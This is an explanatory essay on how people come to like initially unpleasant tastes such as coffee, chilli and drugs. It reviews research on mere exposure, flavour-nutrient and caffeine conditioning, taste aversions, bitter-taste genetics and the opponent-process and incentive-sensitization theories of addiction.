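If mere exposure has the most effect on things that people feel neutral about, it is an unlikely explanation for how people come to like coffee, which many find nasty. *Habituation*, a weakening response to something met repeatedly, may explain the early change. Delplanque and colleagues note that intensive sniffing makes pleasant smells less pleasant and foul ones less foul. Habituation could therefore take a person from disgust to indifference, the first part of the course that Kames described for tobacco, but it can't by itself produce enjoyment. Zajonc's ratings rose from slightly bad to slightly good, so something more than a fading dislike was involved there.

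According to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, people tire of simple things sooner than complex ones because simple things are faster to learn. The spacing of exposures also matters, but once tastings are a few days apart, a longer gap may not help. Eating Smarties four times in 28 minutes made them unpleasant, while tasting daikon twice a week worked as well for children as tasting it once a fortnight.

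There is less evidence about the effect of choice. Horne and colleagues describe an experiment in which children had to eat one snack to get another. The children had liked the two equally but came to rank the first lower. Children who chose the order continued to like both about equally. This suggests repetition works less well when eating feels like a condition for getting something else. But some children in *Tiny Tastes* got a sticker for each tasting, and their liking rose about as much as that of children who got no reward. Getting a sticker for trying a food may feel different from having to finish it before pudding.

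### Does exposure favour the better paintings?

Lasting popularity, which people often treat as a sign of merit, may come partly from repeated exposure. If seeing a picture often is enough to make people like it, a famous Monet may draw crowds as much because people have seen it on posters as because it is good.

Like Burke's example of the barber's block, *Acquired Taste* (2018), an encyclopaedia entry on aesthetics, distinguishes learning to appreciate a thing from shaping one's preferences through habit or conformity. Repeated exposure might help people notice more in a thing, or it might only make them comfortable with it.

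James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell, published evidence in 2003 that familiarity plays a large part in which paintings people prefer. He paired French Impressionist paintings and counted how often each one appeared in books in the university's libraries. Students tended to prefer the more widely reproduced painting of a pair. Editors might have picked the better paintings, so Cutting then showed Impressionist paintings in his lectures for a couple of seconds at a time, with the obscure ones appearing about four times as often as the famous ones. By the end of the course, the students no longer preferred the famous ones.

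All of Cutting's pictures were by accomplished painters. In 2013 the philosopher Aaron Meskin and colleagues tried the experiment with paintings they considered bad, by Thomas Kinkade, whose pictures of glowing cottages sold in enormous numbers but were strongly disliked by critics. They compared these with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students saw the Kinkades, the less they liked them, but their liking for the Millais landscapes did not fall in the same way. Meskin and colleagues suggested that repeated looking had helped the students see what was wrong with the Kinkades.

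They may be right, but something other than quality could explain the difference. If Kinkade's pictures are simpler, students would have tired of them sooner. Mrkva and Van Boven suggest that people's opinions of a thing become more extreme when it stands out, so exposure increases liking less for things they already dislike. And with only one painter on each side, any other difference between Kinkade and Millais might be responsible. A fairer test would use many painters, good and bad, whose work was equally complex and equally well liked at first sight.

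Exposure effects are also weaker for paintings than for other images, and *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports an experiment with painted portraits that found no effect. But Cutting's lectures show that exposure can shift people's preferences between paintings of similar merit. If one good Impressionist painting is more famous than another, its fame is therefore poor evidence that it is better. It is still unclear whether exposure can make people like a bad painting, and Meskin's result gives some reason to doubt it.

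### Chilli

A first mouthful of chilli hurts because the chemical that makes it hot acts on the nerves that signal heat and pain. Many people come to love it, even though the evidence about smells suggests that repeated exposure should not increase liking for something so unpleasant.

Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller (1980) studied how people come to like chilli, both in a village in the Mexican highlands and among Americans. They found regular eaters only slightly less sensitive to the burn than people who disliked chilli, so a loss of sensitivity does not seem to explain the liking. Many said they enjoyed the burn itself, and some liked it best when it was almost unbearable. Like Burke's smoker, they had come to enjoy a sensation that had changed little.

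In the village, nobody forced chilli on small children. They saw their parents and older siblings eating it at every meal, tried a little, and after a few years were adding it to their own food. The village's dogs and pigs had also eaten chilli for years, in scraps, but when Rozin and Schiller offered them a choice, they still chose the food without it. Unlike the children, the animals had not grown up sharing meals with people they admired who enjoyed chilli. Repeated exposure, even combined with nourishment, doesn't seem to be enough to create a liking for it.

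Dogs also differ from children in other ways. Rozin and Schiller also suggested that people enjoy chilli as they enjoy a roller coaster, because the body reacts as if it were in danger while the mind knows that it isn't. A pig may not be able to tell that the danger isn't real. If this is part of why people like chilli, the burn has to keep feeling like a warning, and someone who got completely used to it would enjoy it less.

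## How nourishment and drug effects change the liking for a taste

Burke claimed that people gradually come to like a flavour if it has good effects after they swallow it. This is hard to reconcile with the village animals that never came to like chilli despite years of eating nourishing scraps. Psychologists call a preference learned this way a *conditioned flavour preference*. They can produce one quite easily in rats, but results with food in people are inconsistent. Results with caffeine are more consistent, but come mostly from people who are already mildly dependent on it.

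### A rule for learned liking

Many accounts of this kind of learning start from an equation that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

For coffee, *V* is the liking for the flavour learned so far, and Δ*V* is the change in *V* from one more cup. The symbol λ is the most liking that the drink's after-effect can support, α is how noticeable the flavour is, and β is how readily that kind of after-effect produces learning. Each cup closes a fixed fraction, αβ, of the gap between *V* and λ.

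Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's inborn liking for the taste of coffee is −4, the ceiling λ is +10, and αβ is 0.2. Her first cup adds 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2, which raises her net liking to −2. The second adds 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 and raises it to −0.4. The third adds 0.2 × (10 − 3.6) = 1.28 and raises it to about +0.9, so she now likes coffee slightly. If she keeps drinking it, her net liking will approach +6.

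The equation covers only *V*. Keeping the −4 as a separate term is an extra assumption, and one way to read Burke's claim that the natural and the acquired relish stay distinguishable. On this reading, she still has the inborn dislike at the thousandth cup, but the learned liking outweighs it. Learning might instead gradually eliminate the dislike, leaving nothing to distinguish. Her ratings of the coffee would be the same in either case.

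Under the same rule, if she switches to decaffeinated coffee and it has no good effect at all, λ falls to zero and each cup removes a fifth of what she has learned. Even starting from the full +10, she would dislike coffee again by the fifth cup. That seems far too fast, and animals trained in the laboratory don't behave that way.

### Flavours paired with food in the gut

Food has both a taste and an after-effect, so experimenters have to separate the two. They usually let a rat drink a flavoured, calorie-free liquid while a tube delivers nutrients directly to its stomach. On other days the rat drinks a second flavour and gets only water through the tube. Later it chooses between the flavours.

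In 1968 Garvin Holman gave hungry rats flavoured saccharin to drink and paired one flavour with an eggnog diet delivered by tube. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, reports that the paired flavour then made up about 65 per cent of what the rats drank, and that the preference vanished after twenty minutes. Anthony Sclafani's laboratory found a much bigger effect in 1988, using rats that had as much chow as they wanted and received a starchy carbohydrate by tube whenever they drank, at any hour of the day. The paired flavour made up 96 per cent of what they drank, and the preference persisted through 4 to 40 days of testing in which the flavour brought no nutrients. Hunger is therefore not essential, and the simple rule is wrong about how quickly such a liking fades.

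*Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021), a review that Sclafani co-wrote, adds that these infusions can turn an inborn aversion to bitter or sour tastes into a strong preference. This is the closest animal parallel to learning to like coffee.

Repetition alone does not explain the preference. In a control experiment in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, six animals went through the whole procedure but got water through the tube with both flavours. They took 46 per cent of their licks from one flavour beforehand and the same share afterwards. But they had met both flavours equally often, so the test could not have detected whether exposure made them like both more.

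Holman also tried to get rats to press a bar for food delivered to the stomach. They mostly wouldn't unless the food came with some sensation in the mouth, such as cold or a weak taste of saccharin. He concluded that nutrients make the sensation in the mouth more rewarding, rather than rewarding the pressing directly. This is close to what Burke thought. More recently, mice have learned to lick a dry metal spout for infusions of fat. Sclafani points out that Holman would have counted licking metal as a sensation in the mouth, so this result doesn't clearly contradict him.

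Burke's term for the effect of food, nourishment, is not quite right for sugar. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with an imitation of glucose that gave them no energy, but not one paired with fructose, which did give them energy. The likely reason is that SGLT1, a protein in the intestine, binds glucose and its imitation but not fructose. Real glucose works better than the imitation, so what happens after absorption probably contributes too. A mouse can therefore acquire a preference from a molecule that usually accompanies nourishment even when the nourishment is missing, and that preference would be poor evidence that the drink benefited the mouse.

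### Separate pathways for inborn and learned attraction

Newer experiments trace the route from gut to brain by switching off selected nerve cells. Berthoud and colleagues describe one in which mice had two bottles for 48 hours, one with glucose and one with a calorie-free sweetener. At first the mice drank about the same amount from each, but by the end they strongly preferred glucose. The preference never developed when experimenters silenced either certain neurons of the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, or the brainstem cells those neurons excite. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with fat.

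The finding most relevant to Burke is in *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review of how animals sense sweetness. Silencing certain cells prevented mice from learning to prefer sugar but left them as attracted to sweetness as before. This is good evidence that, for sugar at least, inborn and learned attraction depend on different circuits, which supports writing them as two terms. But in this case both attractions are toward sugar. A stronger test would be to train animals to like something bitter, silence whatever maintains the learned liking, and see whether the original disgust returned. Even separate circuits wouldn't show that a coffee drinker can tell by introspection which one is responsible for her pleasure.

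The route is also less settled than these experiments suggest. In older studies, animals learned to prefer glucose-paired flavours even after surgeons cut the vagus below the diaphragm. Berthoud and colleagues suspect that such crude surgery spared some fibres, that the fibres grew back, or that the nervous system adapted. Those are reasonable guesses, but another mismatch in the review also needs explaining. Galactose excites the vagus about as much as glucose does, yet it produces much weaker preferences.

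A rat that takes nearly all its drink from one bottle has shown a preference, but it may not enjoy the flavour any more than it used to. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* interprets these experiments in roughly this way, proposing that the senses determine at once how pleasant a food is, while digestion affects its longer-run worth to the animal. If so, the tube experiments support only half of Burke's account, because they explain why people would keep coming back to the drink but don't show whether its taste becomes agreeable.

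### Mixed results in people

People can say how pleasant they find something, so experiments with them can test whether nourishment changes liking. Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, used maltodextrin, a nearly tasteless carbohydrate. But 94 per cent of volunteers could pick out the yoghurt that contained it, mostly by its texture, so the researchers thickened the comparison yoghurt until people couldn't tell the difference. Then 52 healthy volunteers took yoghurt home. On two days they ate one flavour with about 100 added calories, and on two other days they ate a different flavour with almost no added calories.

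Afterwards they ate relatively more of the flavour that had come with calories but did not rate it as any more pleasant, so their preference had changed without a change in liking. A second experiment with 61 people, some of them waiting for weight-loss surgery or recovering from it, had the same outcome. It is less convincing because each person got the maltodextrin in whichever flavour they had eaten less of at the start, and low scores tend to rise on a second test anyway. The first experiment assigned the pairings at random. Four days is also very short compared with a lifetime of eating breakfast, and pleasantness may take longer to change.

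*No evidence of flavour-nutrient learning in a two-week ‘home exposure’ study* (Attuquayefio, Parish and colleagues, 2020) tested whether calories make people like a new flavour more. The 83 participants drank 340 millilitres a day of a drink in an unfamiliar flavour, such as lulo or mamey (both tropical American fruits). Some of the drinks contained 112.5 calories and the others contained none. By day 15, the calories had made no significant difference to how much people liked the drink or how hard they squeezed a handgrip to show they wanted it. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

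In his review *Flavour-nutrient learning in humans*, the psychologist Martin Yeomans found a rise in liking in only 9 of 14 human studies, according to Attuquayefio and colleagues. *Flavor-nutrient learning in restrained and unrestrained eaters* (Brunstrom and Mitchell, 2007), one of the successful studies, found a stronger effect in people who weren't watching what they ate. Yeomans suggests several reasons for the failures, including flavours that weren't really new, the wrong dose of nutrients, and people who weren't hungry enough. People may also be learning that a drink is filling, which could make them drink less of it.

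Novelty is the most plausible of these explanations. A laboratory rat has eaten the same chow all its life, so a grape flavour is new to it, while a student in Bristol has tasted thousands of flavours. But the effect was also absent in a study of semi-nomadic herders who had never had a varied Western diet. An earlier experiment on dose had found a modest rise in liking with 112.5 calories and none with larger or smaller amounts, which led some researchers to propose an ideal amount. Attuquayefio and colleagues used that amount and the same set of flavours, and found no rise in liking.

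*A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies* describes a trial in which twelve servings of legumes with added rapeseed oil didn't make adults like the legumes more. It suggests the dose and other food eaten afterwards as possible reasons. Any one of these explanations may be correct, but together they could excuse almost any failure, which was also the problem with Burke's proviso about "proper powers". The rat experiments also had much more favourable conditions, with nutrients arriving at every sip for hours.

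Much of the liking that people credit to nourishment may instead come from pairing a flavour with a pleasant taste. In *Conditioned enhancement of human's liking for flavor by pairing with sweetness*, Zellner, Rozin and colleagues (1983) gave people 24 small samples of one flavour with sugar and 24 of another without. People came to like the sweetened flavour relatively more. Because the samples were so small, the sweet taste is a more likely cause than the calories. Nourishing food very often tastes sweet or fatty, so the two causes nearly always occur together outside the laboratory.

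### New drinks with caffeine in them

Caffeine, one of Burke's examples, is easier to study than food because an effective dose weighs almost nothing. In *Overnight caffeine abstinence and negative reinforcement of preference for caffeine-containing drinks*, Rogers, Richardson and Elliman (1995) gave people an unfamiliar drink at breakfast, with or without 70 milligrams of caffeine, roughly the amount in a cup of coffee. Nobody had taken caffeine since the day before. Moderate users who got the drink without caffeine came to like it less than those who got it with caffeine. Moderate users had also woken up feeling a little low and foggy, which caffeine relieved. Caffeine changed neither the mood of people who normally took very little of it nor their liking for the drink.

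The light users' mood hadn't improved, so they had no agreeable effect to learn from. Their result therefore doesn't show that caffeine makes a flavour pleasant only by ending withdrawal. It also doesn't count against Burke, whose opium user certainly noticed the drug's effects.

Yeomans, Spetch and Rogers (1998), in *Conditioned flavour preference negatively reinforced by caffeine in human volunteers*, compared caffeine-deprived and non-deprived drinkers. Over four days, 36 moderate caffeine users had a fruit tea at breakfast and a fruit juice two hours later, each with or without 100 milligrams of caffeine. Liking for the tea rose among those whose tea contained caffeine and fell among the rest. People who had no caffeine in their tea liked the juice more and more if it contained caffeine and less and less if it didn't. Among people who had already had caffeine in their tea, liking for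 the juice didn't change significantly, whether or not it contained caffeine.

The study split 36 people into four groups of only about nine. Exposure still doesn't easily explain the pattern, because it should have raised liking for all the drinks, and liking for some fell. Someone who feels dull every morning while drinking a particular tea may learn to associate the tea with that feeling, which could explain the falls.

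In *No evidence for latent learning of liking for flavours conditioned by caffeine*, Yeomans, Ripley and Lee (2001) tested whether people who drink caffeine when they are not deprived of it learn a liking that appears only when they next need it. People drank a new flavour with caffeine when they were not deprived, and tasted it again later when they were. They did not come to like the flavour, although people who drank it with caffeine while deprived did.

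The need for caffeine also affects whether people show a liking they have already learned. *Expression of flavour preferences conditioned by caffeine*, by Yeomans, Jackson and colleagues, tested 44 people who had a new drink on four mornings after a night without caffeine. On the fifth morning, some of them got caffeine two hours before tasting it. Ratings held steady if people were in the same state as during training, and shifted significantly if they weren't. In a follow-up, 32 people each had one flavour with caffeine and another without, and the learned liking was significant only when they were short of caffeine. The equation can't represent this effect because it uses a single value of *V* for every occasion. The effect also makes a rating of coffee hard to interpret without knowing when the person last had a cup.

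There is some evidence that caffeine can condition a liking in people who aren't in withdrawal. *Effect of caffeine on the acceptability of novel-flavoured drinks* (Smith, Christopher and Sutherland, 2021) describes a 1996 experiment by Richardson, Rogers and Elliman in which caffeine after lunch changed the drink preferences of people who weren't deprived of it. The proposed explanation is that caffeine relieved the usual slump after a meal, so the liking may still have come from ending something unpleasant.

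The other is a double-blind trial of the stimulants in chocolate. On six mornings, 64 people swallowed a capsule along with an unfamiliar drink. Half the capsules were placebos, and the others held 19 milligrams of caffeine and 250 of theobromine, a milder relative of caffeine. These are about the amounts in a 50-gram chocolate bar. The capsules had the advantage of keeping the drugs' bitterness out of the drink. Liking for the drink rose in the group that got the stimulants, compared with the placebo group. That is surprising for so little caffeine. Every active capsule contained both drugs, so we can't tell from this trial which was responsible.

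Smith and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by dissolving 100 milligrams of caffeine in fruit juice and giving it to 96 people who had gone without caffeine overnight. On a 100-point scale, the juice with caffeine averaged 44 and the juice without it 62, presumably because caffeine is bitter. If people had been learning to like the caffeinated juice, its rating should still have gained on the other's over the five days, but it didn't, even among heavy caffeine users. Liking rose by about six points whether or not the juice contained caffeine, much as would be expected from mere exposure. This was a genuine failure to replicate, in a larger experiment than the 1998 one.

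By contrast, *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population* reports a randomised trial of a lemon soft drink with too little caffeine for trained tasters to detect. People drank more of the caffeinated version and liked it more. Overall, caffeine seems likely to make flavours more pleasant to people who are used to it and have gone without it, and less likely to have much effect on how anyone else likes them.

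Relief from withdrawal can't explain why people start to like coffee, because a twelve-year-old who has never had caffeine isn't withdrawing from it. Sugar and milk could explain it. Yeomans, Mobini and Chambers report in *Additive effects of flavour-caffeine and flavour-flavour pairings on liking* that pairing a flavour with caffeine and pairing it with a taste have effects that add together. Plausibly, sweetness first makes the flavour of coffee tolerable, and caffeine becomes the main reason the drinker likes it once she needs it, though nobody has followed a coffee drinker through every stage.

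### Medicine

If Burke was right about how tea and coffee went from medicines to pleasures, people should come to like the taste of medicines that make them better. Pliner, Rozin and colleagues tested this in *Role of specific postingestional effects and medicinal context* (1985). In their first study, people repeatedly took a distinctively flavoured drug that made them feel better, but they did not come to like the flavour. In the second, people recalled how their liking for various medicines and foods had changed. No kind of symptom relief was especially effective at making a medicine pleasant, and people were less likely to have come to like medicines than foods.

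The second study depends on memory, and people may fail to develop a liking for medicines for reasons unrelated to Burke's theory. Many medicines taste vile, people take them for only a week, and recovery can come days after a dose. Pliner and colleagues suggested a more interesting reason, that swallowing something purely for its effect interferes with enjoying it. That would fit the children in the previous section who came to rank a snack lower when they had to eat it to get another one. It would also explain why relief increases liking for fruit tea with caffeine but not for cough mixture, since the tea drinkers thought they were having breakfast. If the suggestion is right, the apothecary's customers would have learned to like coffee only after they stopped thinking of it as medicine.

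### Aversions after nausea

Animals learn faster from bad effects than from good ones. In *conditioned flavour aversion*, an animal that feels sick after eating something avoids the flavour from then on, often after a single experience. The psychologist John Garcia showed that this learning is selective. *Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, in American Scientist, describes how he gave rats a sweet taste together with a light and a clicking sound, then made them ill with radiation. Afterwards, the rats avoided the taste much more than the light or the clicks. When he used electric shocks instead of illness, only the light and the clicks put them off drinking.

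A sick animal has usually eaten several things, and it tends to avoid the unfamiliar one afterwards. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, researchers gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, half an hour later, an injection that upset their stomachs. Two days later, mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, while those that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water. The rule alone does not predict this difference, because four harmless drinks would leave *V* at zero, the same as for a new flavour. Predicting it requires the further assumption that a flavour becomes less noticeable, with a lower α, once it is familiar.

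Children having chemotherapy make the same mistake about causes and come to dislike foods that did them no harm. According to *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, some children ate an ice cream in an unusual flavour shortly before a treatment that causes nausea. Two to four weeks later, they liked it less than children who had not eaten it or whose treatment didn't upset the stomach. About 63 per cent of children on the nauseating drugs developed an aversion to a familiar food they had eaten a few hours earlier. So did 35 per cent of children on gentler drugs, so nausea can't be the whole explanation.

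Doctors can exploit the error by giving patients an unfamiliar "scapegoat" food before cancer treatment, so that the aversion attaches to that food instead of their ordinary diet, as *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer* describes. This is Locke's honey case produced on purpose, except that these patients may know what made them sick. The aversion is real and the patient would avoid the food, but her aversion is evidence about the drug, not about whether the food is good for her.

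### Why people who taste more bitterness drink more coffee

*Understanding the role of bitter taste perception in coffee, tea and alcohol* (2018) reports that people who find caffeine especially bitter tend to drink more coffee. The researchers used data on up to 438,870 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had no taste tests, so they predicted each person's sensitivity to three bitter substances from genetic variants. This method, *Mendelian randomization*, is useful because people inherit their variants more or less at random at conception, before upbringing or habit can have any influence.

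For each standard deviation increase in predicted sensitivity to caffeine, people drank 0.146 more cups of coffee a day, or about one a week, and their odds of drinking more than four cups a day were 1.2 times as high. They drank 0.081 fewer cups a day for the same increase in predicted sensitivity to quinine, and 0.021 fewer for PROP, the thyroid drug that some people can't taste.

The rule doesn't predict this result without some further assumption, for instance that a clearer signal raises the ceiling. People may learn to like bitterness because it signals caffeine, and those who notice it more may learn better, which the equation represents as a higher α. But α affects only the speed of learning, and UK Biobank's volunteers joined in middle age or later, when most coffee drinkers would have reached the ceiling long ago. A stronger taste should also mean a larger inborn dislike to overcome.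 The variant might instead influence coffee drinking by some route other than taste.

Tea also contains caffeine, but the pattern for tea was reversed, and people who were more sensitive to caffeine drank less tea. The researchers explain this by saying that people who drink a lot of coffee have less room for tea. This explanation is sensible, but the learning theory had not predicted it.

Other genetic studies suggest that taste plays a smaller role. Cornelis and van Dam (2021), in *Genetic determinants of liking and intake of coffee and other bitter foods*, note that genome-wide studies of coffee drinking have found variants related to caffeine's action in the body, but none related to taste. They add that those studies ignored whether people took milk or sugar, which could hide an effect of bitterness. *Association Analysis of Bitter Receptor Genes in Five Isolated Populations* did find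 a link between liking coffee and variants of one bitter receptor, TAS2R43. Even so, one cup a week is a small difference, and we can infer very little from it about any individual coffee drinker.

### Does the liking spread to similar tastes?

Burke predicted that a man who had learned to enjoy opium would still find squills as nasty as anyone else does. Kames thought that such a man would like the taste wherever he found it. The equation allows for both outcomes. Let *s* be the share of the learned liking that carries over to a new bitter taste, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for an exact match. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a settled coffee drinker's liking for a new and equally bitter drink would be −4 + 10*s*. If *s* is 0.2, she rates the drink at −2, so she dislikes it half as much as a novice would but still takes the honey, as Burke expected. If *s* is above 0.4, she enjoys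 the drink, as Kames expected.

The tube experiments do not clearly support Burke. A rat trained on grape prefers it to cherry, but the usual procedure also teaches the rat that cherry brings only water, which would sharpen the contrast. A fair test would use a flavour that was new to the rat but similar to the trained one.

The genetic findings on coffee weakly support Burke. If liking coffee meant learning to like bitterness in general, people more sensitive to quinine should also drink more coffee, but they drink less. However, coffee contains bitter compounds besides caffeine, and the study's participants didn't taste anything. Burke is probably right about tastes as different as grape and cherry, but Kames could easily be right about similar ones, such as coffee and a bitter herb.

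## Tolerance, withdrawal and wanting without liking

Kames thought the relish for tobacco eventually declines while the pain of going without it keeps growing. In the learning rule for coffee, by contrast, each cup adds to the liking until it reaches a maximum and stays there. The rule leaves out *tolerance*, the smaller effect of the same dose after repeated use, and *withdrawal*, the bad state that follows when a regular user stops. Psychologists have two main theories of how a drug can become harder to give up for someone who enjoys it no more than before, and the theories differ on whether withdrawal is the main cause.

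### The opponent-process model

In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) proposed that any strong feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, triggers an opposing response in the nervous system. The first response, *a*, starts quickly and ends when its cause does. The opposing response, *b*, starts later, and builds and fades slowly. At any moment, the person feels the difference, *a* − *b*. With repeated exposure, *b* starts sooner, grows stronger and lasts longer, while *a* hardly changes. If the exposure stops for long enough, *b* shrinks back to its original size.

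Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dose of a drug always produces a first response of 10 and that regular use raises the opposing response from 2 to 8.

| | Before the dose | During the dose | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 0 | 10 − 2 = +8 | 8 |
| Regular user in withdrawal | −8 | 10 − 8 = +2 | 10 |
| Regular user just after withdrawal has passed | 0 | 10 − 8 = +2 | 2 |

On a scale where 0 is an ordinary mood, the new user rises from 0 to 8. The regular user starts at −8, because the opposing response to her last dose has outlasted the dose itself, and rises to 2. She feels worse than he does both before and during the dose, but she gains 10 points and he gains 8. If both would pay 50p for each point of improvement, she will pay £5 for the dose and he will pay £4. An economist who saw only the payments might conclude that she enjoys the drug more.

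The value of a dose depends heavily on timing. If the same woman sits out her withdrawal, a dose is worth only £1 to her until disuse has weakened *b* (last row).

A larger dose helps her only briefly. If the opposing response settles at four-fifths of the first response, as it has here, she needs a first response of 40 to get back to +8, and when that response wears off she will be at −32.

*The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) lists tolerance and withdrawal among the main effects of repeating a strong experience. The model explains both with a single assumption about *b*. It also explains why most pleasures don't lead to addiction. A laboratory dog that gets one M&M goes tense and stares at the experimenter's hand, but loses interest after 15 to 30 seconds. The craving fades before the dog needs another sweet to relieve it. Kames said that honey doesn't become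 a habit because intense pleasures cloy. Solomon and Corbit's account would instead attribute this to the brevity of the craving that follows honey.

Solomon and Corbit's best measurements come from dogs that received electric shocks. At first, a shock raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats a minute. When the shock stopped, the rate often fell 20 to 30 beats below normal and recovered within about a minute. After several sessions, the shock barely raised the rate, but afterwards it could drop more than 50 beats below normal and take two to five minutes to recover. Their model predicts this pattern, though the measurements are of heart rate, not feelings. For opiates, they relied on earlier writers' descriptions of users who, after some weeks, lost the initial rush and felt only "normal" on the drug.

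The model is also vaguer than the arithmetic suggests. Solomon and Corbit wrote that you find the opposite of a feeling by looking at what follows it. They denied that hate is the opposite of love, because a bereaved person feels grief. Under this definition, the after-effect is always opposite in quality, whatever it turns out to be. The model's predictions about whether the after-effect is pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it grows, can still be wrong.

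The model also covers experiences that start out unpleasant, so it should apply to chilli. Novice parachutists are often terrified during the jump and stunned after it, while experienced ones are tense during the jump and elated afterwards, sometimes for hours. If chilli worked the same way, a regular eater would find the burn mildly unpleasant and enjoy the relief when it faded. But many of the people Rozin and Schiller studied said they enjoyed the burn itself, so the model can be at most part of the explanation.

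### Does coffee do more than end withdrawal?

Many coffee drinkers believe a morning cup makes them brighter and more alert than they would otherwise be. Sceptics think it mainly undoes the effects of a night without caffeine. In the model's terms, they disagree about how close *b* has come to *a*. If *b* now equals *a*, the cup takes a regular drinker from −10 to 0.

Comparing coffee with a placebo in regular drinkers who have abstained overnight cannot show whether caffeine lifts mood above normal or only relieves withdrawal, because a rise of 10 points looks the same whether it starts from −10 or from 0. Giving caffeine to people who rarely have it is more informative. In Rogers and colleagues' breakfast experiment, caffeine improved mood only in people who were used to it. That favours the sceptics, but it also poses a problem for the opponent-process model, which predicts that light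 users should feel best of all because they have built up little opposition. The dose may have been too small to show this effect, or some people may be light users because they have never got much benefit from caffeine.

The experiments with caffeine after lunch and with the stimulants in chocolate suggest that relief from withdrawal isn't the whole explanation, since the people in them didn't seem to be in withdrawal. Both are weaker evidence on this question, because a drink can become more attractive without making people feel noticeably more awake. Since people choose whether to be light users, a better test would randomly assign half of a group of regular drinkers to give up caffeine for several weeks, then test everyone with caffeine and with placebo. If caffeine only ends withdrawal, the people who gave it up should feel as well on placebo as the others do on caffeine.

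Whichever side is right, the coffee does bring relief. Someone who goes from −8 to +2 after a cup is 10 points better off than she was before it. The sceptic argues that she would be at about zero anyway if she had never started drinking coffee.

### Wanting that outlasts withdrawal

People often relapse after completing detoxification, sometimes months or years later, as Robinson and Berridge (2024) point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. If people took drugs mainly to end withdrawal, they should be safe from relapse once it was over. The worked example doesn't explain relapse, since a former user whose opposing response has faded has no more reason to take the drug than he had before his first dose. Cocaine is also a problem for the withdrawal explanation, because it is addictive but causes only weak withdrawal.

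Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, published their alternative in 1993. It starts from *sensitization*, the growth of some drug effects with repeated use, the reverse of tolerance. In susceptible animals, repeated, intermittent doses make the drug release more dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's mesolimbic system. The change lasts for months or years after the last dose. They argue that this dopamine produces wanting, not liking, so a susceptible user will want the drug more and more, especially when something reminds him of it, whether or not he enjoys it as much as he used to.

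In this theory, "wanting" is in quotation marks because it means something narrower than the ordinary word. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that it need not involve a conscious goal. It refers to the pull that a smoker can feel towards a packet of cigarettes on the table even while sincerely wishing to quit.

### The evidence on dopamine

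In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine caused pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge believed it at first. Berridge had been measuring how much rats liked tastes by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as newborn babies do. He and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to suppress the licking, but the drugs didn't. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never went to get food or water, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put sugar solution into their mouths. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then they gaped at it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it.

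The doubt about babies' faces also applies to rats' faces. If the licking is only a reflex, losing dopamine could end the rat's enjoyment without changing its licking. This makes the results from people more important, because people can say whether they like something.

Parkinson's disease leaves patients short of dopamine. According to Robinson and Berridge, they still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about such things. Some treatments for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges that can become compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Other patients crave their own medication and visit several neurologists to get more of it, although they don't necessarily like it more than anyone else does. These patients are probably the best human evidence for the theory,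 because the change in their dopamine came from a prescription rather than from whatever leads people to take up drugs.

People can also want something without noticing that they want it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users sincerely said that both were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

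Robinson and Berridge also describe rats that came to want something painful. Researchers stimulated each rat's amygdala whenever the rat was near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. So wanting without any liking is possible, at least when an experimenter stimulates the brain directly. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this happens in only a few extreme cases of human addiction.

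### Objections to the theory

One critic argued that the theory fails because addicted people often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree that the enjoyment often persists, but say the theory only requires wanting to grow out of proportion to liking. They accept some blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high.

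This finding is a bigger problem for the opponent-process model and for Kames's account, which both predict that the pleasure shrinks. Robinson and Berridge noted in 1993 that there was very little objective evidence of tolerance to a drug's euphoria, even though clinicians widely believed in it. Users often raise their doses, but they might do so because they have become tolerant to the unpleasant effects and can stand more. The safer conclusion is therefore that people can come to want a drug much more without enjoying it more, not that they generally enjoy it less.

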